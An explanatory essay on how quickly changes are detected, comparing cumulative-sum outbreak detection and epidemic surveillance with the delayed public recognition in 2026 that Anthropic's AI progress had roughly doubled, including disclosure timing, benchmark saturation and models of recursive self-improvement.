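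The detector then keeps a running total of the scores, resetting it to zero whenever it would go negative. Without the reset, a long quiet period would build up a large negative total, and a real outbreak would have to cancel it before anyone noticed. The alarm sounds when the total reaches a set threshold, here 2.5:

| Day | Positive samples | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | −0.7 | 0 |
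| 2 | 24 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 21 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 28 | +1.1 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 27 | +0.9 | 2.7 (alarm) |

No single day in the table is extraordinary. A rule based on only one day's count would need that count to be much higher to give the same confidence, because it would discard the evidence from earlier days.

The threshold determines how cautious the detector is. Xie and colleagues give an example in which the average shifts at the 500th observation by an amount too small to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the detector caught the shift 60 observations later. With a threshold of 1, it would have been quicker but would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

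### What caution costs

A threshold of ln γ guarantees that false alarms come at least γ days apart on average. The threshold of 2.5 in the table therefore guarantees an average gap of only 12 days. A laboratory willing to accept one false alarm per 100 days would set the threshold at 4.6.

After a constant change, the total climbs by a fixed average amount each day, which is 0.5 in the example. Dividing the threshold by that amount gives the delay:

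delay ≈ ln γ / (average daily score after the change)

At one false alarm per 100 days, the delay is about nine days. At one per 10,000 days, ln γ is twice as large, so the delay doubles to about 18 days.

An epidemic does not stay at its new level, so each day provides more evidence than the last. Suppose that the excess over the normal count is A × e^(rt), in noise with a constant standard deviation σ. For a detector tuned to this curve, the average daily score is the square of the excess divided by 2σ². The score therefore grows at a rate of 2r, twice as fast as the epidemic. Adding it up to time t gives approximately

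A² × e^(2rt) / (4rσ²)

The alarm sounds when this reaches ln γ. Solving for t gives

delay ≈ (1/2r) × [ln(ln γ) + ln(4rσ²/A²)]

The false alarm rate now appears only inside a double logarithm. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) proves a result of the same form, in which the delay grows as (1/2r) × ln(ln γ) when false alarms are rare. It also proves that, to a first approximation, no detector with the same false alarm rate can achieve a shorter delay. The constants inside its logarithm differ slightly, but this does not change how the delay depends on γ.

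Going from one false alarm per 100 days to one per 10,000 again doubles ln γ. This time the extra delay is ln 2 / (2r), which is exactly half a doubling time:

| Mean time between false alarms | Delay, constant change | Extra delay, 3-day doubling | Extra delay, 7-day doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 9 days | – | – |
| 10,000 days | 18 days | 1.5 days | 3.5 days |
| 1,000,000 days | 28 days | 2.4 days | 5.5 days |

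An agency can thus eliminate 99% of its false alarms, and the outbreak will be only about 1.4 times as large at detection as it would have been otherwise. Better data can save more time than a looser threshold. By the same formula, halving the noise σ brings detection forward by one doubling time, twice the gain from accepting a hundred times as many false alarms.

The result assumes steady noise. Counts of a rare disease become more variable as they rise, which weakens the evidence from the later days. If the noise comes only from chance in the counts, the evidence grows at a rate nearer r than 2r, and the same reduction in false alarms delays detection by up to about one doubling time instead of half, which is still a small delay. The theory also assumes that the normal level is known, which is a more serious problem. In February 2020 influenza was changing from week to week, and a detector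 that treated ordinary influenza variation as noise of a fixed size would have raised false alarms far more often than its threshold was set to allow.

The agency also doesn't know the growth rate in advance. Liang and colleagues have the detector try a range of growth rates and starting dates each day and keep the combination that best fits the recent data. The delay is the same to a first approximation, but the detector has to recalculate over a window of past days instead of updating one total.

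### A test on COVID-19 waves

Braca, Gaglione and colleagues (2020), in *Decision Support for the Quickest Detection of Critical COVID-19 Phases*, applied a version of the detector to the second wave in 14 countries. They tracked the ratio of each day's smoothed case count to the previous day's, rather than the number of cases. This ratio is below one while an epidemic shrinks and above one while it grows. With one false alarm per 10,000 days (about 27 years), the average delay ranged from about 3 days in the Netherlands to just under 20 in Spain. In Italy the alarm would have sounded around 18 July 2020, but the government did not adopt severe restrictions until early November.

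A live system would have been slower. Braca and colleagues smoothed the data with a 21-day average that included counts from later days, which a live system would not yet have. If the average was centred on each day, the value for 18 July needed counts up to 28 July. They acknowledge the problem and suggest other filters for live use.

Their choice of signal also means that caution adds more delay. When an epidemic starts to grow steadily, the number of cases rises exponentially, but the ratio between consecutive days' cases moves to a new level and stays there. Because this change is constant, the delay rises with ln γ instead of ln(ln γ). For a wave that grows by 1% a day, their figures imply that going from one false alarm per 100 days to one per 10,000 adds about 14 days of delay. At 6% a day, it adds less than half a day. An advantage of the ratio is that the share of cases detected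 doesn't affect it, as long as that share is constant.

Braca and colleagues conclude that governments often acted late in the second wave. The detector's results can't establish this, because they show whether an epidemic is growing, not whether the growth justifies closing shops. When cases grow 1% a day, they take ten weeks to double, and a government might reasonably begin with milder measures. Liang and colleagues tried their own detector on three American areas in the summer of 2021, and in each area it gave a clear signal of a new wave in late July.

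### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The theory gives the number of days that caution adds to detection, but an agency still has to choose γ. *Bayesian Epidemic Detection in Multiple Populations* (Shatskikh and Ludkovski, 2015) assigns one penalty to a false alarm and another to each period of delay after an outbreak has begun. Each week the agency compares the expected penalty for announcing an outbreak now with that for waiting for more data, and it announces when the penalty for waiting is higher. A fixed rule, such as announcing when the probability of an outbreak passes 70%, doesn't account for how the penalties compare.

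In their model of two neighbouring regions, an outbreak in one makes an outbreak in the other more likely. The agency should therefore accept weaker evidence of an outbreak at home when the neighbouring region has one. They point out that American influenza surveillance worked largely state by state, although high levels of influenza in Arizona are relevant to anyone watching for an epidemic in California.

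A simpler calculation shows how the costs set γ. False alarms cost F each and come once every γ days. Outbreaks begin λ times a day, each day of delay costs D, and the detector's average daily score after a constant change is s. The total daily cost is

F/γ + λ × D × ln γ / s

This is lowest when γ = F × s / (λ × D). For the laboratory with s = 0.5, suppose that an outbreak begins every 1,000 days. If a false alarm does as much harm as 30 days of delay, perhaps because the government closes schools, the best γ is 15,000 days. If an alarm only sends a team to collect more samples, and so does as much harm as a third of a day's delay, the best γ is about 170 days, and the alarm comes about nine days sooner than in the first case.

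That is a good reason to have more than one level of alarm. A small first response can follow weak evidence, while drastic measures wait for the results. The environmental strategy that Demarsh and colleagues modelled does this by sampling constantly, and more intensively when outside reports suggest a threat. Without a small first response, an agency must either ignore weak evidence or overreact to it.

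### Is early detection worth the money?

There is a serious argument that early detection is not worth its cost. A new system is useful only if it raises the alarm sooner than would have happened anyway. A pathogen that spreads as easily as measles and makes people visibly ill will fill hospital beds within weeks, so a surveillance system can gain only days, and officials may spend some of those days confirming the finding. If a sewage sample turns positive on day 10 and confirmation takes a week, but hospitals would have raised the alarm on day 15, the system has gained nothing.

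Surveillance can also be very expensive. Testing a random 1% of Britain's population every day would take about 680,000 samples. If collecting and sequencing each one cost $1,500, the total would be about $370 billion a year, more than Britain spends on its whole health service. Liu and colleagues point out that early detection reduces harm only if it leads to a coordinated early response, so a warning is wasted if nobody has decided what to do with it.

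The argument about price is the easiest to answer. A laboratory can mix swabs from thousands of people and sequence the mixture. One large sequencing run a day might cost $10 million to $20 million a year. The main expense is then collecting the swabs, which costs about $250 million a year even at a dollar each. Sampling sewage avoids that expense, but the pathogen is more diluted, so more sequencing is needed. IFP, an American think tank, proposes spending up to $100 million a year on a national metagenomic system that returns results in one or two days. Because IFP is campaigning for the system, its claim that the system would avoid hundreds of billions of dollars in losses calls for more caution than its budget figure.

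Each day gained prevents more infections when growth is fast, which weakens the argument about days. The argument also fails for a pathogen that spreads without symptoms. Someone with HIV can feel well for ten years while infecting others. If a similar virus spread through the air, hospitals might notice nothing until much of the population had caught it, and a system that tested sewage or pooled swabs could detect it years earlier. How much a government should pay for such a system depends on how likely that kind of pandemic is. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that, but a cheap system could be worth buying even if it would probably miss the outbreak.

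In *The Value of Environmental Surveillance for Pandemic Response* (2024), Nascimento de Lima, Lim and colleagues model a pandemic like COVID-19 and estimate that environmental sampling lowers first-year deaths by 11%, from 149 to 132 per 100,000 people, and yields a net benefit of $1,620 per person. For a country of 330 million people, that is about $530 billion, or more than 5,000 years of the spending IFP proposes. Even if such a pandemic came only once a century and the true benefit were a tenth of the estimate, the benefit would be about five times the cost. This is consistent with the poor result for sewage in Wuhan, because the estimate includes the value of information that guides the response throughout a pandemic, while Liu and colleagues looked only at the date of first discovery.

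The lack of a response is the hardest part of the objection to answer, and even supporters of the technology accept it. The Center for Health Security's *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026) calls for health agencies to put response protocols, staff and decision-making processes in place while they build the detection system. It warns that the technology could otherwise become an expensive way of generating data. A government that can afford only one should probably start with the response, which is useful however the warning arrives.

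### The 7-1-7 target

The 7-1-7 target allows seven days for detection, one for notification and seven for an early response, such as investigating the cases and confirming their cause. Because each stage has its own time limit, a country that misses the target can see which stage took too long.

When the first clock starts depends on what counts as emergence. If it started with the first infection, hospitals could hardly ever meet the target. An outbreak that doubles every three days has produced about five infections after a week. If 3% of infected people need a hospital bed, there is about a 14% chance that any of the five ever will, and that patient would probably not arrive until the following week. Seven days is more realistic if the clock starts when the first recognisable patient falls ill. The target then measures how well clinics and laboratories report what they see, but we can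 learn little from it about silent spread.

Wuhan's record in December 2019 is mixed by this standard. Zhang Jixian's report came 17 days after the first known patients fell ill, or 29 days after the estimated first infection. Her hospital warned promptly enough to meet the target for notification, but the government then took 24 days to confirm spread between people, which missed the target for response.

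The Ebola outbreaks that stayed small despite taking up to 33 days to confirm suggest that missing the detection target does less harm when a disease grows slowly. COVID-19 left much less room for delay. The hospital system that Liu and colleagues simulated would have cut Wuhan's detection time from 17 days to 14 at best, still twice the seven-day target. Notifying the authorities and completing a response within the eight days the target allows would have saved 16 of the 24 days that followed detection. At Wuhan's estimated doubling time of just under four days, an outbreak grows by a factor of about 1.7 in three days and about 17 in 16 days.

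## How late was the recent acceleration of AI research noticed?

Anthropic's models began to improve faster around October 2025. On 5 November 2026, METR published its finding that the pace had about doubled. For part of the time between, there was too little evidence to detect a change. Later, people inside Anthropic knew more than people outside it, much as officials in Wuhan knew of Zhang's patients weeks before the government confirmed that COVID-19 spread between people.

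The length of the detection delay depends on what counts as the event. An outbreak begins with a first infection, even if nobody can find it, but a change in the pace of research has no such starting point. Anthropic's warning threshold is one way to define the event.

### The threshold of July 2026

Anthropic crosses its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained earlier rate and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra notes that a speed-up from faster growth in computing power or other inputs does not count.

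The threshold's wording makes it fairly sensitive, which suits an early warning. Anthropic can cross it before its data show a full doubling because an expectation is enough, and nobody has to prove causation first because AI need only be a plausible cause.

The baseline has the opposite effect. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 15 points a year on some index, but 18 a year during their best sustained stretch. The threshold is then 36 points a year, twice the best rate, rather than 30, twice the average. Two analysts with the same data could therefore disagree about whether the company had crossed it.

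### What Anthropic disclosed, and when

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's progress changes pace, as METR later estimates |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's risk report rates the risk from automated research as very low |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview scores far above earlier models |
| May | METR finds the February report's evidence inadequate |
| June | Anthropic describes an eightfold rise in code per engineer |
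| July | The new threshold takes effect; the next risk report covers models up to 15 July |
| 14 August | Anthropic reports an acceleration still below twofold |
| 12 August to 29 October | METR's staff work at Anthropic |
| Early November | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR publishes its assessment |

In the February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. The argument relied on a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because other evidence supported it, including METR's own tests of the model.

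METR's most important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A survey about whether AI can replace researchers may miss such a speedup. American laboratories made a similar mistake in February 2020, when they looked for COVID-19 mainly in travellers. METR asked for a larger survey and for measures that change early.

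Anthropic published several such measures in June. *When AI builds itself* put daily code contributions per engineer at eight times their earlier level. It called the figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" but still a sign of acceleration. Tom's Hardware listed others. Claude's success rate on the hardest and vaguest coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. In a recurring test of how much a model can speed up training code, the result had risen from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026.

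These figures describe work that goes into research and are hard to convert into a rate of progress. In a note of 8 July, METR (2026) considered two extremes, both consistent with the eightfold figure. If more code cannot replace other work, such as choosing experiments, researchers must be coding at least 23 times as fast and spending the saved time elsewhere, which raises their overall output 2.75-fold. If code is a near-perfect substitute for other work, they have almost doubled their coding hours and produce only 4.2 times as much code per hour.

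Benzinga's article on the August report, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), stated that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. A security writer's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because models were scoring too near the maximum on its best task-based tests for the tests to tell them apart.

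Anthropic also showed METR a private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

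### What METR measured

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on its assessment of Anthropic for just over eleven weeks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

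The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. An index of this kind is needed because no single benchmark works for long. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* explains that a test can compare models only while they score somewhere in the middle. The index therefore combines many tests. It gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D, and chooses them so that the predicted score

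1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

matches the real ones as closely as possible, where a describes how sharply the test separates models. Hard tests then extend the scale that easier ones began, as long as some models have taken both.

On this scale, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

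METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that guess, if the pace of progress rose to 1.9 times its old level, AI's contribution alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is 0.72. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities work, so outsiders cannot rule out that a shift between the two contributed.

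Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR said the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could help other developers go faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they would with a published dataset, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

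### Did AI cause the acceleration?

METR obtained a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers. It suggested that this might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, offers another explanation for the late-2025 acceleration. OpenAI's progress on the public Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but sped up by a similar factor in late 2025. The late-2025 acceleration may therefore be the same one-off gain from large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later, and need not involve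 AI doing research.

This would also help explain the figure of 1.4. If OpenAI was already moving at the faster pace before October 2025, adding its models raises the earlier rate and makes the later increase look smaller.

METR partly allows for the objection, because it thinks causes other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Its 80% figure applies to the acceleration as it stood a year later. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration and AI assistance could have sustained it. But METR's reasons for attributing most of the current pace to AI are redacted, so outsiders cannot check whether this happened. nostalgebraist's account is a good reason to treat the 80% figure as tentative, but a weaker reason to reject it, since METR saw internal measures that nostalgebraist did not.

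The length of the delay also depends on when, or whether, AI assistance became the main cause of the acceleration. If it did so only in the spring of 2026, METR found an AI-driven acceleration after about seven months, not thirteen. If it never did, METR found a real change in pace on time but attributed it to the wrong cause.

### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the main assessment. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, reads the report and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company has already crossed it. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently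 meet" the threshold, which implies that it had not yet done so.

The AECI estimate alone cannot settle this, because its central value is just under two. If the uncertainty above that value follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio exceeds two. METR also acknowledged that the historical rate it used might have been unusually slow. The threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate, and comparing against a faster rate would lower the ratio. But Anthropic only has to expect a doubling, and it would find that hard to deny with a central estimate just under two and rising. Cotra's reading therefore seems more natural for November. For July, METR's "plausible" is about as much as the public evidence supports.

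### The year and the sixteen weeks

There are two delays here, with different causes. About a year passed between the change of pace and METR's publication. From 15 July, when Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold, it took 113 days, or about sixteen weeks, for the public to learn of it:

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Last models covered to start of METR's access | 15 July to 12 August | 28 |
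| METR's work at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | 78 |
| End of access to publication | 29 October to 5 November | 7 |

At 1.9 times the old pace, Anthropic's models improved in those sixteen weeks by as much as they would once have improved in thirty.

Detection delay ends when someone who can act knows, and Anthropic could act sooner than anyone else. By 14 August, 30 days after the cut-off, it had written in the private report that exceeding a factor of two was plausible. The remaining 83 days were a delay in informing outsiders, such as governments, who might also have wanted to respond.

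The reporting schedule adds further delay. According to Enterprise DNA's *Anthropic's Risk Report*, the August report covers the 141 days from 24 February to 15 July. If a model crosses a threshold at a random moment in such a period, the public waits an average of 70 days for the period to end and another 30 for the report to be published. A crossing in the first week would not be reported for more than five months. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight powers over the company, could have asked for an external review of the August report but did not.

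### How soon could anyone have seen the change?

Some of the year's delay was unavoidable, because one good model isn't enough to establish a trend. The cumulative-sum detector can roughly estimate how much. The new trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year, according to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), so the old one was about 15. After the change, the gap between the models and the old trend grows by a little over one point a month.

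Suppose that a company finishes a new model every two months, and that scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 or 3 points. Both numbers are guesses. When a model lies x points above the old trend, it adds x²/(2σ²) to the detector's running total on average, where σ is the scatter:

| Months after the change | Points above old trend | Running total, scatter of 2 | Running total, scatter of 3 |
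|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 19.7 | 8.7 |

If one false alarm per hundred models is acceptable, the alarm level is 4.6. The detector reaches it with the third model if the scatter is small and with the fourth if it is larger, six to eight months after the change. For a change in October 2025, the alarm would sound between April and June 2026. Accepting one false alarm per twenty models lowers the level to 3.0, and the alarm sounds one model, or two months, earlier. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the old trend is known exactly and that the detector is set for a change of the right size.

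People did notice a jump in capability in April. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about two months after Claude Opus 4.6, and *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, converted the increase in index score into task lengths. Opus 4.6 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person about 12 hours. By this conversion, Mythos Preview had the same chance on tasks that take 87 hours, a gain of nearly three doublings.

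However, a jump is different from an acceleration. A company that trains one unusually large model moves to a higher line and may then continue along it at the old slope, so an observer can distinguish the two only by looking at later models. dprkay found that METR's data fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. If the old slope was 15 points a year, the same detector would need about four more models, or eight months, to distinguish that from a jump alone. An outsider who began counting in April would still be unable to tell in November.

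The indices also disagreed. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found no clear explanation for why Anthropic's index and Epoch's differed. His best guess was that Anthropic's included more coding and other multi-step work by AI agents, while Epoch's depended more on mathematics at the top end. The choice of test had also mattered in 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models on other measures but not on WeirdML V2, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code.

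Expectations probably slowed recognition too. Anthropic reported in the spring that Mythos Preview had made its staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* judged a true fourfold speed-up of all the staff's work very unlikely. This doubt was reasonable, because people estimate their own productivity poorly. But people who strongly believe nothing has changed need more evidence to be convinced, so they recognize a real change later.

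In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) was surprised that METR's estimate of a 1.9 speed-up had surprised so many people, including METR's own team. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, and it then put it at about 1.7 in the documentation for a later Haiku model. METR's estimate continued a series that anyone could have followed from late September.

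### Tests that ran out of difficult tasks

The best-known outside measure of AI capability failed when it was most needed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* expresses capability as a length of time. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

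On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks in the suite take a person 16 hours or more. If a system succeeds on about half of such tasks, a success rate estimated from five of them has a standard error of 22 percentage points. If doubling the system's horizon raised its success rate on those tasks from 50% to 65%, the 15-point difference would be smaller than the standard error, so METR could not reliably have detected the doubling. It would need about 45 such tasks for the difference to reach twice the standard error.

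Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, warned on 2 April that the chart might soon be obsolete. Extending it requires longer tasks, which are slow and expensive to make because someone has to spend days on each to establish how long it takes. If the horizon doubles every four months, tasks ten times as long extend the chart by only about thirteen months, because a tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. Similarly, a test ten times as sensitive detects an epidemic only about 3.3 doubling times earlier.

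METR released its replacement suite on 20 November, 28 weeks after the notice. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new evidence about public models, and the rest of its title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new capability evaluations, which METR's staff scored and considered useless. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did.

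These results matter for interpreting AECI. Developers can train a model intensively on work that a computer can mark, such as coding and mathematics, and most benchmarks measure these abilities. Choosing a research direction is much harder to mark. Progress on well-specified tasks could therefore have doubled in pace while the judgement that research also requires improved more slowly. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own.

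Saturation affects AECI too, though less abruptly. By the formula above, a test responds most to a small gain in capability when the model scores 50%. At 95% the same gain moves the score only a fifth as much, and at 99% about a twenty-fifth. Models increasingly score near the top of Anthropic's benchmarks, so AECI is least precise for the newest models, the ones needed to detect a change of slope.

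Other methods also had problems in the same months. METR had been measuring how much AI speeds up software developers by timing their tasks. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explained that many developers now had AI agents working on several tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. As with COVID-19 testing in a country whose laboratories were nearing capacity, the share of the speedup being detected fell as the speedup grew.

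### Models that outsiders cannot test

Even with a perfect test, outsiders would have noticed the acceleration late, because companies use their best models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's June essay includes a chart of code output that marks separate dates for internal access to Mythos Preview and its announcement. If models are released three months after internal use begins, someone who tests only public models sees every change at least three months late.

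It also leaves them with fewer points. Mowshowitz thinks that the public models alone could defensibly be read as showing a single jump at Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models on METR's chart make that reading untenable. Adding the most recent of these raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. There are few internal models, though. dprkay notes that two share their dates with public models and score within 1.7 points of them, about three weeks of progress at the new pace. Each pair may be two versions of the same model, in which case the internal one adds little independent evidence.

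METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, so some measurements stay private for a while. It says the gap between starting a measurement and publishing it can be significant. An evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, mostly because software breaks and people have to check for cheating, and METR doesn't have the staff to test every release. In the spring it had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

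### How much of the delay was avoidable?

Someone with access to Anthropic's internal scores would probably have needed at least about six to eight months to notice the acceleration, so better arrangements could have cut the thirteen-month delay by at most five to seven months. Outsiders limited to public models could have cut it by less. They would have seen the April jump, but they could hardly have established a new slope much before the autumn, and even then they could not have shown that AI was the cause.

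An outside team working inside the company might have done the same assessment in the spring. Half a person-year is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size, and METR's May review had already identified acceleration short of full automation as the gap in the company's argument. It is less certain that the team would have reached the same conclusion, because it would have had fewer models to compare, and one of them would have been Mythos Preview, whose jump had several possible explanations.

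The sixteen-week delay was easier to shorten. METR needed eleven of those weeks for its assessment, and an independent check is worth some delay. But Anthropic could have told the public that the question was open before the check was finished. If its August report had included the sentence it had shown METR, which said that exceeding a factor of two was plausible, the delay would have been 30 days instead of 113.

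## Does AI research capability grow in a way that makes delay as costly?

A week's delay was harmful in March 2020 because infections were multiplying. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but the harm from a delay in assessing them also depends on whether that speed is steady, rising or falling.

### Four growth laws

Suppose that a quantity stands at 100 and is growing by 69 units a year. Nobody looks at it for 16 weeks, about as long as the public waited to learn that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold. The table compares four growth laws that share this starting point:

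- linear growth, which continues at 69 units a year
- exponential growth, with a doubling time of one year
- faster-than-exponential growth, in which the speed is proportional to the square of the size
- growth that levels off along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 200

The last two columns show the effect of the same delay a year later.

| Growth law | Added by a delay now | Growth factor | Added by a delay next year | Growth factor |
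|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 21 | 1.21 | 21 | 1.13 |
| Exponential | 24 | 1.24 | 48 | 1.24 |
| Faster than exponential | 27 | 1.27 | 743 | 3.28 |
| Levelling off | 21 | 1.21 | 12 | 1.07 |

The four growth laws are hard to tell apart at first, but a year later the same delay adds 12 units under one of them and 743 under another. Even an observer who knows the current speed exactly can't tell how much a delay next year would add. In a young epidemic, we can infer exponential growth from the mechanism, because each infected person infects others at a fairly constant rate, but researchers disagree about the mechanism for AI.

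The third quantity would become infinite after about 17 months, which is impossible for anything real. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth of this kind is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, because the time each cycle of the feedback loop takes would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Suppose that each generation of AI systems doubles research capability and takes half as long to build as the one before. If the first takes six months, an unlimited number of generations would fit into a year. But if no generation can take less than a month, capability can at most double every month, which is fast but only exponential. Growth can also be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, for example if every generation takes six months but the first multiplies capability by 2, the next by 4, and the next by 8.

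### How AI research could feed itself

AI research needs labour, from people or AI systems, to think of ideas and write the code that tests them. It also needs experiment compute, the computing power that runs the tests. Labour and compute together produce better algorithms, which make AI systems more capable for the same amount of computing power, and more capable systems supply more research labour. But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which works against this loop.

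Let A be the efficiency of the algorithms. A simple model of the loop is

growth rate of A = X × A^(a − b)

where X depends on the number of staff and chips. When A doubles, the extra AI labour multiplies research input by 2^a, but the next doubling needs 2^b times as much input. The outcome depends on the ratio a/b, which we can call the feedback strength, f.

If f is above one, progress compounds. Suppose labour and compute matter equally and doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles the supply of labour, so a is 0.5. Suppose also that b is 0.25. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 16% less time than the last, even without new staff or chips. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings would occur within just over three years.

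If f is below one, progress slows down when staff and chips are fixed. If they keep growing exponentially, as they have so far, progress settles at a steady pace that is

1 / (1 − f)

times as fast as it would be without AI labour. With a at 0.5 and b at 1, f is 0.5, so the pace of algorithmic progress doubles and then stays there. Feedback that is too weak to sustain itself can therefore still double the pace of research. The doubling at Anthropic could be nearly the whole of the acceleration, or it could be an early stage of a much larger one.

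People often blur this distinction in public debate. Two economists writing for METR (2026) blame much of the confusion on the term "recursive self-improvement", which people define very differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, which requires only that f be above zero, and others mean a runaway process.

Higher economic output can also strengthen the loop by paying for more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic feedback alongside the technological one and finds that growth becomes explosive if together they outweigh diminishing returns. In the paper's simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

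The feedback is also delayed, because the model that speeds up research is older than the model that benefits. Anthropic argued in the spring that even if AI had sped up its progress, the speedup would have come from models older than Mythos Preview. Redwood Research pointed out that this should increase concern, since a more capable model would presumably speed up research further.

### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

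Cotra worked backwards from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers. The calculation starts from "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. AI labour speeds up only algorithmic progress. If algorithms used to provide two-thirds of total progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, because 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. If they provided half, they must improve three times as fast. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

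Next, Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important, so that algorithmic progress is proportional to √labour × √compute. This is a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. With compute unchanged, researchers need four times the labour to double the pace and nine times to triple it.

The estimate rises further if ideas become harder to find as research advances. Suppose that total research input had to double every year to maintain the old pace. After four months at 2.5 times that pace, algorithms have made ten months of progress and are six months ahead of schedule. Ideas are then harder to find by a factor of √2, and since progress depends on the square root of labour, labour has to double to compensate. The required increase in labour therefore rises from 6.25-fold at the start to 12.5-fold. Cotra's estimate for today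 is about tenfold, though substantially higher or lower values are plausible.

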